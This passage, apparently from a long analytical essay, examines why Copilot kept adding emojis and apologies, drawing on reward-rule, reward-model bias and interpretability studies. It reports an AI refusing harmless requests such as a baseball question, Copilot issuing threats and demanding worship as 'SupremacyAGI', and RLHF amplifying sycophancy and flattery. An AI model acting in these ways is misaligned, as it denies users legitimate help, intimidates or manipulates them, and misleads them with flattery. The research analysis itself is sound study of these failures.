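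But a component that looked for apologies would not have added devil emojis to threats, and a slow connection could also cause a delay. A rule for adding emojis to apologies would also have been odd for Microsoft, whose writing advice page *emoticons, emoji* warns against using emoticons when there is a serious problem.

A third possibility is that the model was continuing the pattern of its own earlier text. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how this can change a chatbot's character. Once a chatbot has agreed with a false belief, that agreement is part of the text it is continuing, which makes further agreement more likely. In the same way, using one emoji after promising to avoid them could make a second more likely, and one hostile sentence could lead to many more. Copilot's repetitive list of threats looks very much like the result of this process.

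Later experiments measured similar effects on accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and that making the models larger did not solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20% and led to new errors with a similar structure, even when a model had correctly recognized that the attempt was wrong. By analogy, writing "Oops, I'm sorry" would not have been enough to stop Copilot from repeating the mistake.

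These studies did not look at emojis, but they reduce the need to assume that tuning caused the repetition, especially since *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that earlier answers influenced later ones in base models too. However, a tendency to repeat cannot explain the first emoji. A habit from tuning is an obvious possible cause.

The fourth explanation dates from February 2023, a year before the emoji request. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that Microsoft might have trained Bing Chat to use emojis all the time, and that the model would then have imitated the personality of the kind of writer who does that. On this view the emojis helped produce the moodiness, and apologies had no special role. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 examined whether models infer a character from a style, but the Copilot conversations offer only weak evidence on that question. Roach's milder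 request produced emojis without the hostility, and Copilot could also be hostile when the prompt had nothing to do with emojis. Understanding AI describes a prompt from the same month in which users called Copilot "SupremacyAGI", and Copilot demanded that they worship it.

The explanations lead to different predictions, which Microsoft could have tested.

| Explanation | Emojis in apologies for ordinary mistakes | A change that should stop the repeated emojis |
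|---|---|---|
| Tuning tied emojis to apologies | More common than in other turns, by a wider margin than in the base model | Retraining on apologies without emojis |
| A separate component added them | Visible to the user but absent from the main model's output | Switching off the component |
| The model continued its own text | No more common than in other turns | Deleting the first emoji before the model continues |
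| The model imitated an emoji-heavy writer | Common in every kind of turn | Training the model to use few emojis anywhere, which should also calm its tone |

More than one explanation could be true. For example, tuning could have caused the first emoji, and the model's tendency to continue its own text could have caused the rest. Deleting the first emoji would then prevent most of the later ones, even though tuning had started the problem.

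### How one slip could lead to many apologies

The commenter who blamed fine-tuning also offered an explanation for why Copilot kept using emojis. In this account, the first emoji went against the user's request, so the model had something to apologize for. The apology brought another emoji, which called for another apology, until the model instead explained the emojis as a joke.

Two probabilities are enough to describe this loop. Let q be the chance that an emoji triggers an apology, and p the chance that an apology contains an emoji. After one slip, the first apology comes with probability q. For a second apology, the first has to happen, contain an emoji and trigger another, which has probability q × pq. Each further apology multiplies the probability by pq again. Adding them up gives the average number of apologies after one slip:

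q + q(pq) + q(pq)² + … = q / (1 − pq)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an emoji triggers an apology 90% of the time and 80% of apologies contain an emoji. The average number of apologies is then 0.9 / (1 − 0.72), or about 3.2. If only 5% of apologies contain an emoji, the average is 0.9 / (1 − 0.045), or about 0.9, so the model usually apologizes once and stops.

The chance of a long run differs even more. Four or more apologies follow a single slip about 34% of the time in the first case and about 1 time in 12,000 in the second. When p and q are both close to 1, the loop can go on very long. With p at 0.95 and q at 1, it averages 20 apologies.

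The formula may also explain why ordinary conversations with Copilot did not end this way. Users rarely mind emojis, so q is normally close to zero and there is no loop, however many emojis the model uses. The user's request raised q by turning each emoji into a mistake. It should also have lowered p, but evidently not by enough.

The same reasoning applies to commas. An apology such as "Sorry, I used a comma" itself contains a comma, so p should be high. If Copilot had slipped and apologized, it could have fallen into the same kind of loop. Roach reports no such loop. Either Copilot seldom slipped, or it didn't apologize when it did, as a person might well not for a comma.

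The formula assumes that p and q stay constant, but in real conversations they can change. Copilot's replies moved from apologies to jokes and threats, so the chance of another apology must have fallen at some point. If the model was continuing its own pattern, p would have risen with each emoji. Suppose p is 30% for the first apology, 60% for the second and 90% from then on, with q still at 0.9. The average is then about 1.8 apologies, compared with 1.2 if p stays at 30%. A model with a fairly weak tendency to use emojis could therefore still occasionally produce a long run.

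A long run of apologies does not by itself show that Copilot's emojis were tied to its apologies. The length of the run depends on p and q, while coupling depends on how p compares with the rate of emojis in other turns. With q at 0.9, a model that put emojis in 80% of all its turns would average 3.2 apologies after a slip, even though its coupling score would be zero. Tuned model A in the earlier table is strongly coupled, but only 2% of its apologies contain an emoji, so it would average fewer than one. Testing whether Copilot's emojis were tied to its apologies would have required a count of the emojis in Creative mode's ordinary replies. Roach noted that there were a lot but did not count them.

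## What reward rules and raters pay for, 2024 to 2025

Nobody outside Microsoft knows what Copilot's training rewarded. For other models, developers and researchers have published reward rules, reward models and the ratings behind them, so outsiders can check how much reward a model could get for an apology, a hedge or an emoji. Some rewards were deliberate, such as an OpenAI rule that refusals should contain an apology. Others arose because raters or reward models favored a style that nobody had asked them to judge.

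Whether a reward ties a style marker to a speech act depends on which replies it applies to. Rewarding emojis in every reply and rewarding them only in apologies will both produce more apologies with emojis, but only the second will necessarily change the coupling score.

### A rule that refusals must apologize

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 rubric already called for an apology in plain refusals. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a more elaborate OpenAI method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted closer control over refusals than human ratings had given them. In one of their experiments, some raters favored replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

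Their example policy assigns each request one of three kinds of reply. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement of inability. Someone who asks about ways to harm themselves should get a soft refusal, which declines with an apology that acknowledges how the person feels. Other requests, including requests to classify or summarize text about harmful subjects, should get an answer.

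The method turns this policy into a reward in four steps:

1. Researchers break the policy into "propositions", which are yes-or-no statements about a reply. One is that the reply contains a short apology. Others are that it states an inability to comply, or that it criticizes the user's request.
2. A second language model, the grader, reads the reply and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1.
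3. Rules combine the propositions into five classes, ranging from "ideal" to "disallowed". The probability of each class gives five more numbers.
4. A formula multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model.

If φ stands for the grader's numbers and w for their weights, the formula is:

total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

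Hard refusals use 20 of these numbers, soft refusals 23 and answers 18. In their main experiments, the researchers generated four replies of differing quality for each request, and a program adjusted the weights until the better replies scored higher by a set margin.

The value of an apology depends on the request. When a request calls for a hard refusal, an ideal reply must contain an apology, and when it calls for a soft refusal, the apology must be empathetic. When a request calls for an answer, an apology belongs to none of the five classes, so the rules neither require nor forbid it. It still enters the sum with its own weight, which the fitting program can make positive or negative. The weight may well be negative, because the poor replies to such requests include needless refusals, which often contain apologies. Whatever the weight, this is a clear case of deliberate coupling, because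 the rules require "I'm sorry" in refusals but not in answers.

The grader checks for apologetic wording, and its examples include "I'm sorry" and "I'm sorry for any confusion." It does not check whether the model has done anything to apologize for, so the polite "I'm sorry" that Austin distinguished from real apologies also earns the reward.

Mu and colleagues measured how often models replied in the ideal style to requests that called for a hard refusal. Their results for medium-sized models show what each stage of training contributed.

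| Training | Replies in the ideal refusal style |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning that included ideal refusals | 56.2% |
| The same, then preference tuning without the rules | 0% |
| The same, then preference tuning with the rules | 76.7% |
| Preference tuning with the rules, but no example refusals | 61.7% |

A model could learn the style by imitating examples alone, but preference tuning removed it when the reward did not include the rules. In a separate test with reward weights set by hand, multiplying the weights by ten raised the share of replies with the ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5%.

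These percentages measure more than apologies, because an ideal refusal must also be brief and must not lecture, so a model can apologize and still score 0%. When asked how to make a bomb, a larger model with only helpfulness training began, "I apologize, but I cannot and do not want to provide information", and then explained its role at some length. The model trained with the rules replied, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." It used the same sentence to refuse a request for malicious code. In these examples, the rules replaced a long apologetic refusal with a short one, so the examples are not evidence that the rules introduced the apology.

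The apology also appeared in refusals of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety ratings answered a question about stealing a base in baseball with "I am sorry, but I can't assist with that request." An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the test set. The researchers traced this to the ratings for harmless requests, which included too few low-scored refusals. Safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to make refusing a harmless request score almost as well as answering it.

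### Formats that raise a reward model's score

Reward models can also favor styles that no written rule mentions. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested seven patterns: length, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. For the main test, they collected chatbot replies that contained a pattern, made a copy of each with the pattern removed, and had a judge choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each pattern. A judge that ignored the pattern should have picked the original about half the time.

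The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the pattern, counting ties as half a win.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |

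Six of the seven judges favored bold type, but they differed sharply on emojis. Tuning a model against Skywork-Critic would probably increase its use of emojis, while tuning it against FsfairX would probably reduce it. Preference tuning therefore does not necessarily encourage emojis.

Zhang and colleagues compared winning and losing replies in several preference datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots. Both GPT-4 and the human voters tended to choose replies that were longer or used bold type, lists or exclamation marks, but only GPT-4 tended to choose replies with emojis. Developers often use a strong model's judgments in place of human ratings, so the reward can favour features that people don't prefer.

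The tests pooled all kinds of replies, so they provide little evidence about coupling. A judge that rewarded emojis in apologies and penalized them in technical answers could still average near 50%. Running the same test separately on apologies and on other replies would show the difference without new human ratings.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote replies to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Comparing two rewrites kept side effects of the rewriting from favoring one version. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

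Lists caused the least disagreement between reward models and people, at about 15%, because people liked them too. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two replies had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

When Bharadwaj and colleagues used three commercial chatbots as judges, the chatbots chose the flattering version of a response 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The example of flattery begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", and chatbots also use "You're absolutely right" when they concede a point. A developer who relied on such judges could reward the phrase in replies where the user had corrected nothing. But the flattering versions differed in more than their opening phrase, so the phrase alone may not explain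 the preference.

### From a few hundred comparisons to a habit

Very little data is enough to give a reward model a preference for a format. Zhang and colleagues started with up to 71,600 comparisons and removed those containing the format they were testing. They trained a reward model on the rest, then repeated the training with a small number of added pairs in which the version with the format always won.

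Without the added list pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. This rose to 77.5% when list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most. The same share of pairs about bold type raised the win rate for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. Doubling the list pairs to 1.4% added only two more points, so most of the effect came from the first few hundred examples.

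The researchers then used these reward models to tune chat models. In the first experiment, a Llama 3 chat model wrote five replies to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The researchers trained the chat model on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Bold type and lists became more common after every run, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither format. This suggests that removing examples of a format does not remove the preference for it.

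The effect was stronger when the model kept learning from its own new replies. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues began with a version of Llama 3 that used fewer lists and less bold type, then alternated between collecting fresh replies and training on them. After one round with 20,000 pairs, the formats were about as common as after a single long run with 60,000 pairs, and later rounds made them even more common. The researchers argue that models learn to add lists first because this is easier than improving what they write.

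These tuning experiments covered only bold type and lists. An emoji preference might spread the same way, but only the tests on judges included emojis. The experiments also counted formats across all replies, so they show that a reward can make a style more common overall, but not whether it became more tied to any speech act.

### Hedges lose reward

OpenAI suspected in 2022 that its raters had encouraged InstructGPT to hedge, but later data from other projects suggest the opposite. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities, using 30 common ways of wording an answer. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with "strengtheners" such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and answers with "weakeners" such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

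The same researchers looked at the human comparisons used to train this reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the replies that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, a small difference equivalent to about 11% lower odds of a hedge in the chosen replies. Expressions of certainty were also slightly less common in the chosen replies. Raters therefore favored plain statements over both, and they disliked hedges a little more than expressions of certainty.

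The reward model's penalty looks much larger than the human preference. The gap between two reward scores usually represents the log-odds that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring reply, so a gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers would mean that a rater chooses the plain one more than 99% of the time. The two measurements are not fully comparable, since one uses short questions about capitals and the other uses a broad mix of conversations. A hedge is more out of place in an answer about a capital city than in medical advice.

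The change seems to come from preference tuning. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised version both used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the preference-tuned version used more strengtheners. The researchers could separate the two stages of tuning only in this family, because for Llama 2 they compared base models with versions that had been through both.

Readers are also more likely to trust an answer that leaves out a hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* describes a game in which 25 people saw the opening words of a chatbot's answer to a hard trivia question and decided whether to trust it. They trusted plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as confident ones. When the chatbot began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer instead about 90% of the time.

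Reward models still penalized hedges two years later. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a major benchmark, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. When both versions of an answer were wrong, every model scored the one without the hedge higher. When only the correct answer had a hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

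Reward models can penalize hedges such as "I'm not sure" but favor vagueness, which is another kind of caution. Those in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study often scored vague replies, which made many broad claims and few specific ones, higher than precise ones. A model tuned on both tendencies could learn to replace "I'm not sure" with claims too general to be wrong.

These studies tested hedges in answers, but people also hedge refusals, as in "I don't think I can." If reward models penalize hedges only in answers, tuning will make hedges rarer there but not in refusals. Hedges will then be more strongly tied to refusing, even though nobody rewarded hedged refusals. If the penalty is the same in both, hedges will become rarer in both, and the tie need not change.

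### What human raters choose

Most of this research began with a list of suspected biases. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead let a program find the features that distinguish one reply from another. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each reply into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. Subtracting one reply's numbers from the other's gives the difference between them. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits such numbers into features of which few are active at once, breaks the difference into 32 features, with about four active for any pair.
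2. A language model reads pairs with high values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "refuses user's request". A second model checks the description against 300 other pairs.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance that raters prefer a reply, after adjusting for length.

They applied this to seven preference datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. HH-RLHF contains the ratings used to train Anthropic's early assistants. PRISM and Community Alignment come from people who were asked to discuss their values with chatbots, while the Reddit data use upvotes on comments as ratings. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. On average, the features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, so a handful of describable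 differences explained much of what raters chose.

In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset, and cautious or noncommittal framing lowered it by 21. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but voters overwhelmingly chose the other reply. HH-RLHF raters had the opposite preference and marked replies down by 14 points for going along with violent or illegal requests.

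HH-RLHF raters also marked down replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, again by 14 points. This fits the findings about hedges, but the feature combines a style, expressing uncertainty, with an act, deflecting the question. The estimate therefore doesn't separate replies that say "I'm not sure" and then answer from those that say it and stop. The only HH-RLHF feature whose description mentions apologies has the same problem, because it groups them with refusals and pleasantries as replies that do not address the prompt.

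No emoji feature appears in the results for any of the seven datasets, so the introductory diagram showing emojis raising the win rate by 15 points seems to be an illustration. The closest measured feature is an informal, expressive tone, which includes emojis, jokes and exclamations. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred this tone, but it was the one PRISM raters disliked most of the twelve traits compared across datasets.

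Zhang and colleagues found that Arena voters did not favor emojis, which does not necessarily contradict the Arena result from Movva and colleagues. Voters could enjoy a lively reply for its jokes without caring about its emojis. Movva and colleagues also used later and larger releases of the Arena data, so the voters and chatbots were different.

Raters within one dataset can disagree too. In Community Alignment, replies in prose lost 48 points against replies with lists, but an estimated 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. A single model trained on everyone's ratings will give those people lists as well.

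### One coefficient cannot reveal a coupling

Movva and colleagues' regression gives each feature a single coefficient, which is its average effect across a whole dataset. This is suitable for finding out whether raters like emojis. To find out whether they like emojis more in apologies than elsewhere, the regression needs another term:

log-odds of preferring a reply = c₁ × emoji + c₂ × apology + c₃ × (emoji and apology together) + length

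Each item stands for the difference between the two replies. The coefficient c₁ is the value of an emoji in replies that do not apologize, and c₂ is the value of apologizing. The interaction coefficient, c₃, is the extra value of an emoji when the reply is an apology. If c₃ is zero, raters value emojis equally in apologies and in other replies.

Leaving out that term can hide a strong effect. Suppose an emoji adds 1 to the log-odds that an apology is preferred and nothing for other replies, and that apologies make up a tenth of the pairs in which only one reply has an emoji. In a regression with one emoji coefficient, that coefficient would be roughly 0.1. It would be the same if emojis added 0.1 in every kind of reply, although only the first pattern would reward using emojis more in apologies than elsewhere.

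Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a similar test for a different question. They suspect that raters under emotional strain may come to favor replies that offer immediate comfort. If so, tuned models should become more comforting mainly when users are in distress, whereas a general preference for warmth would make them warmer in every kind of conversation. To tell these apart, they would check for an interaction between prompt type and model. The paper reports no data.

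Estimating an interaction for emojis would take a very large dataset. Suppose 2% of 100,000 pairs consist of two apologies, and 2% of apologies contain an emoji. Only about 78 pairs would then have an emoji in just one of the two apologies. Researchers could avoid this shortage by adding or removing emojis themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did, and asking people to judge the results.

### When a reward changes the coupling score

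Preference tuning usually pursues two aims at once. It raises the reward, and it limits how far the model drifts from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this stage. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and a number β sets how heavily drift counts against the model. If tuning finds the best possible balance, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x becomes:

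π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tuning multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A smaller β makes these factors differ more between replies.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why tuned models agree too readily with users, though their β is the inverse of the one here. They prove that tuning makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with the exponential factor across the reference model's replies. Their proof applies to any behavior that can be scored, including adding an emoji.

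Consider two apologies that are identical except that one ends with an emoji, and suppose the emoji adds a bonus b to the reward. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z and everything the two replies have in common:

π*(with emoji) / π*(without) = [π_ref(with emoji) / π_ref(without)] · exp(b/β)

The bonus multiplies the odds of the emoji by exp(b/β), so the log-odds rise by b/β. If emojis earn the same bonus in other turns, the log-odds rise by the same amount there. The coupling score is the difference between the two log-odds, so it stays the same.

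If the bonus is b₁ in apologies and b₂ in other turns, they do not cancel:

new coupling score = old coupling score + (b₁ − b₂)/β

The table applies this to a reference model with the rates from the first invented example of a coupling score, 2% and 0.2%.

| Change in reward, divided by β | Emojis in apologies | Emojis in other turns | Coupling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.2% | 2.3 |
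| Bonus of 3 everywhere | 29% | 3.9% | 2.3 |
| Bonus of 3 in apologies only | 29% | 0.2% | 5.3 |
| Penalty of 3 outside apologies only | 2% | 0.01% | 5.3 |

The uniform bonus makes an existing coupling visible. Before tuning, one apology in 50 contains an emoji, so a user might never notice a pattern. After tuning, more than one in four apologies contain one, compared with about one in 25 other replies. The user could mistake this for a newly trained coupling, as with tuned model B in the first section's table.

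A uniform bonus could also explain how Copilot fell into a loop of apologies without any reward specific to apologies. The earlier example of a long run of apologies assumed that 80% of them contained an emoji. A uniform bonus of about 5.3 would raise the emoji rate in apologies from 2% to 80%, and the rate in other turns from 0.2% to 28%. Roach's remark that Creative mode used many emojis fits this explanation, but it also fits several others.

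The last row shows the developer described earlier, who keeps emojis out of ordinary answers without thinking about apologies. Keeping them out raises the score as much as rewarding emojis in apologies does. The same calculation applies to hedges if reward models penalize them in answers but not in refusals.

A mild preference among raters could produce a bonus of 3. Under the usual model of ratings, a reward gap of 0.3 corresponds to raters choosing the emoji version 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.1 in their DPO experiments, and dividing 0.3 by 0.1 gives the bonus of 3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a preference that moves from 50% to 53%, which changes the reward gap by about 0.12. With the same coefficient, that change would make the favored reply about 3.3 times as likely relative to its alternative.

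### What the calculation assumes

The formula describes an optimum, but real training stops early, so changes may be smaller than the formula predicts. Training also adjusts one set of shared parameters, so a bonus meant for apologies may affect other turns.

The calculation treats an emoji as the only relevant difference between replies, but the apologies with emojis may also be friendlier or shorter, and those traits may earn their own rewards. The score could then change even if the emoji bonus is uniform. Shapira and colleagues show that averages can mislead because a few replies with very high rewards can dominate when tuning is strong.

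The bonus must also be the same for any reply that contains an emoji, however many it has. If a reward model instead adds b for each emoji, a reply with three gains 3b. If the reference model's apologies tend to have one emoji and its birthday greetings several, a per-emoji bonus will increase emoji use faster in the greetings.

Tuning of this kind can only reweight replies that the reference model might already give. If the reference model never puts an emoji in a refusal, no bonus in the formula will create one. Supervised fine-tuning isn't limited in the same way, because developers can supply any examples they like.

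The cancellation holds exactly for a single prompt, or for prompts with similar emoji rates. Suppose the 2% in the example is an average of two equally common kinds of apology, with emojis in 4% of apologies for small mistakes and none in apologies for serious ones. A uniform bonus of 3 would raise the rate for small mistakes to 46% and leave the rate for serious ones at zero. The average would then be 23% instead of 29%, and the coupling score would fall from 2.3 to 2.0, even though every turn got the same bonus. A comparison before and after tuning should therefore calculate the change for each kind of apology before averaging.

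## What probes and ablations find inside tuned models, 2024 to 2025

Two models could have the same coupling score for emojis and apologies but produce it in different ways. A developer who wants to keep the apologies and drop the emojis might find that easy in one model, while in the other, training against emojis would also make the model apologize less.

To see which kind of model they have, researchers can examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at every layer. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, and an activation extends further along that direction when the property is stronger. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as "this reply apologizes", from the activations. An ablation removes something inside the model, such as one direction, so that researchers can see what behavior depends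 on it.

No published study seems to use both probes and ablations on apologies and emojis. The closest results are about the features that chat tuning adds to a model and those that preference tuning relies on.

### Three ways a model could tie an emoji to an apology

A tuned model could have a single feature for something like "contrite message" that makes both apologies and sad-face emojis more likely. If so, a probe trained to detect apologies would also predict these emojis in replies that do not apologize, and removing the feature would reduce both apologies and emojis.

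The model could instead have separate features for apologizing and adding an emoji, with the apology feature activating the emoji feature. Tuning could create this link or strengthen one already in the base model. Probes would find two different directions. Removing the apology feature would make emojis rarer, but removing the emoji feature would not affect apologies.

A third possibility is that the emoji depends only on the words just before it. If 😔 often followed "sorry" in training, the model may add it after any "sorry", even in "I'm sorry about your father's illness". A probe might still detect a feature for apologizing, but removing that feature after the model had written "sorry" would not affect the emoji.

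### Features that only the chat model has

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It works in three steps:

1. Both models read the same web pages and chatbot conversations, and the researchers record the activations at a middle layer.
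2. The crosscoder learns 73,728 features, of which about 100 are active for any one token. Each feature has a single strength at each token, which applies to both models, but a separate direction for each model.
3. The crosscoder tries to rebuild both models' activations from the active features. If a feature is no help in rebuilding the base model's activations, its direction for that model shrinks almost to zero, and the researchers classify it as chat-only.

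A crosscoder trained the usual way classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but a further check found that about two-thirds of them were also present in the base model. The training had penalized large directions, which pushed some of the base model's directions to zero even when they were useful. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active features. This left 134 chat-only features, only one of which failed the check. By comparison, 62,373 features had directions of similar size in both models.

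Several chat-only features respond to kinds of requests that the model refuses. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people. The researchers artificially activated each of these two while the model read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature, the reply began "I cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home", though it went on to give some information. With the stereotype feature, the model warned about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese. Neither reply opened with an apology, so these features could trigger a refusal without producing "I'm sorry". Two examples are too few to show how often that happens.

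Another chat-only feature becomes active after the model has refused. Almost all of its activity (96.6%) falls on template tokens, the special tokens that mark where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. The paper's two examples are refusals to insult Swiss people and to say where Paris is. Both contain "I'm sorry", so the feature could be responding to the phrase rather than the refusal. Researchers could check by testing it on "I can't help with that" and on "I'm sorry about your father's illness".

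This feature becomes active only after the refusal, so it cannot have caused the refusal's "I'm sorry", but it could affect the next reply. Anthropic reported in 2022 that an early assistant could get stuck giving evasive answers after one objectionable request. A feature that records an earlier refusal is one possible mechanism.

The paper's summary table describes 15 of the chat-only features. Some relate to refusals, and others respond to things like jokes, requests for a summary and false statements by the user. None concerns apologies, emojis or hedges. This is only slight evidence against a trained coupling, because tuning could strengthen a link between two features that the base model already has. Both would then be among the shared features, which the researchers left mostly unexplored. A crosscoder of this kind also represents features in one layer and does not trace how one feature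 activates another.

Other work suggests that tuning often changes existing features. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared several preference-tuning methods and found that all preserved most of the base model's features. One method, ORPO, weakened many of the features it preserved.

A habit as narrow as adding emojis to apologies might also escape this kind of search. When Minder and colleagues compared a Gemma chat model with a version further trained on medical text, their improved crosscoder found no features unique to the medical model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder designed for narrow training, which reserves some features for differences between the two models. In a test on ten models that researchers had deliberately trained to have some unusual behavior, it found a relevant feature in all ten, while crosscoders of the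 type Minder and colleagues used succeeded on five at most.

### Tuning has most effect at the start of a reply

Minder and colleagues also tested which features affect what the model writes. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added selected features from the chat model and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Across 512 replies, they measured how far this hybrid's predictions were from the chat model's, using KL divergence.

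With no features added, the gap was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens measured as over full replies. (The researchers skipped the first token of each reply.) The 2023 token comparison also found the largest shifts near the start. Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap in the early tokens and 59% over full replies.

Template tokens account for much of this effect. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on these tokens. In another test, the hybrid received the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. It matched the chat model at least as closely as a hybrid that received the more chat-specific half of a set of 3,176 features. Much of what tuning changes therefore seems to depend on a few tokens that come before the reply. Some features active on these tokens may reflect only that the chat model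 has learned the format of a conversation.

These results are more useful for studying "I'm sorry" than for studying emojis. An opening apology comes where tuning has its largest effect, and the model may be set to apologize before it writes a word. An emoji at the end of a paragraph comes later, where the crosscoder misses more. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered slightly more than the part it reconstructed.

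### Which features preference tuning relies on

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) studied preference tuning by confining it to features with plain labels. The researchers left a chat model unchanged and added a small trainable adapter at one layer. A sparse autoencoder splits the activation at that layer into features. The adapter uses the same activation to strengthen or weaken some of these features, and the adjusted activation continues through the model.

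The researchers trained adapters for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on pairs of replies, one rated higher than the other. Training reduced a preference loss, which is low when the model gives the better reply a clearly higher probability per token than the worse one. The adapter lowered this loss from 6.99 to 2.58 in the 2B model and from 6.09 to 2.46 in the 9B model. Fine-tuning the whole model brought it to 2.19 and 2.74, respectively. Because both models were already chat models, these experiments show only what additional preference tuning relies on and don't explain what first turned a base model into an assistant.

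Another language model sorted the features by reading a short description of each one and judging whether it was related to alignment and whether it was related to formatting, which the researchers call style. The instructions listed refusal, evasiveness, honesty and flattery under alignment, and punctuation, lists, special characters and formality under formatting. They didn't mention apologies or emojis. An emoji would probably count as a special character, but a feature for apologizing might not fit either category.

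One of the researchers also labeled 300 features per category for each model without seeing the program's answers. Agreement ranged from 0.448 to 0.764 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the 2B model, the researcher agreed with only 27 of the 49 features the program had labeled as alignment features. In the 9B model, the program found only 23 of the 67 style features the researcher had identified.

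For the ablation, the researchers canceled the adapter's changes to every feature in a category. The features themselves stayed in the model.

| Adapter changes removed | Preference loss, 2B | Preference loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both categories | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (no adapter) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

In the 2B model, removing the changes to style features undid 58% of the adapter's improvement, while removing those to alignment features undid 1%. The figures for the 9B model were 21% and 6%. This fits the evidence that raters and reward models favor certain formats. But removing both sets of changes left more than half of the 9B model's improvement intact, so style explains only part of it.

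The categories also differed in size, so Ferrao and colleagues divided each increase in loss by the number of features in the category. An average style feature mattered about 37 times as much as an average alignment feature in the 2B model and more than five times as much in the 9B model. They calculate that these ratios would still be at least 21 and 3 even if every misclassified feature had no effect.

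The adapters badly damaged the models. On a test of school mathematics, the 2B model's score fell from 53 to 7 and the 9B model's from 76 to 0. Many replies ran words together without spaces. Ordinary fine-tuning also ruined the 2B model's mathematics, but it raised the 9B model's score slightly, to 78. The 9B adapter therefore lowered the loss differently from ordinary fine-tuning, so its use of style features may be a poor guide to what happens in a working chat model.

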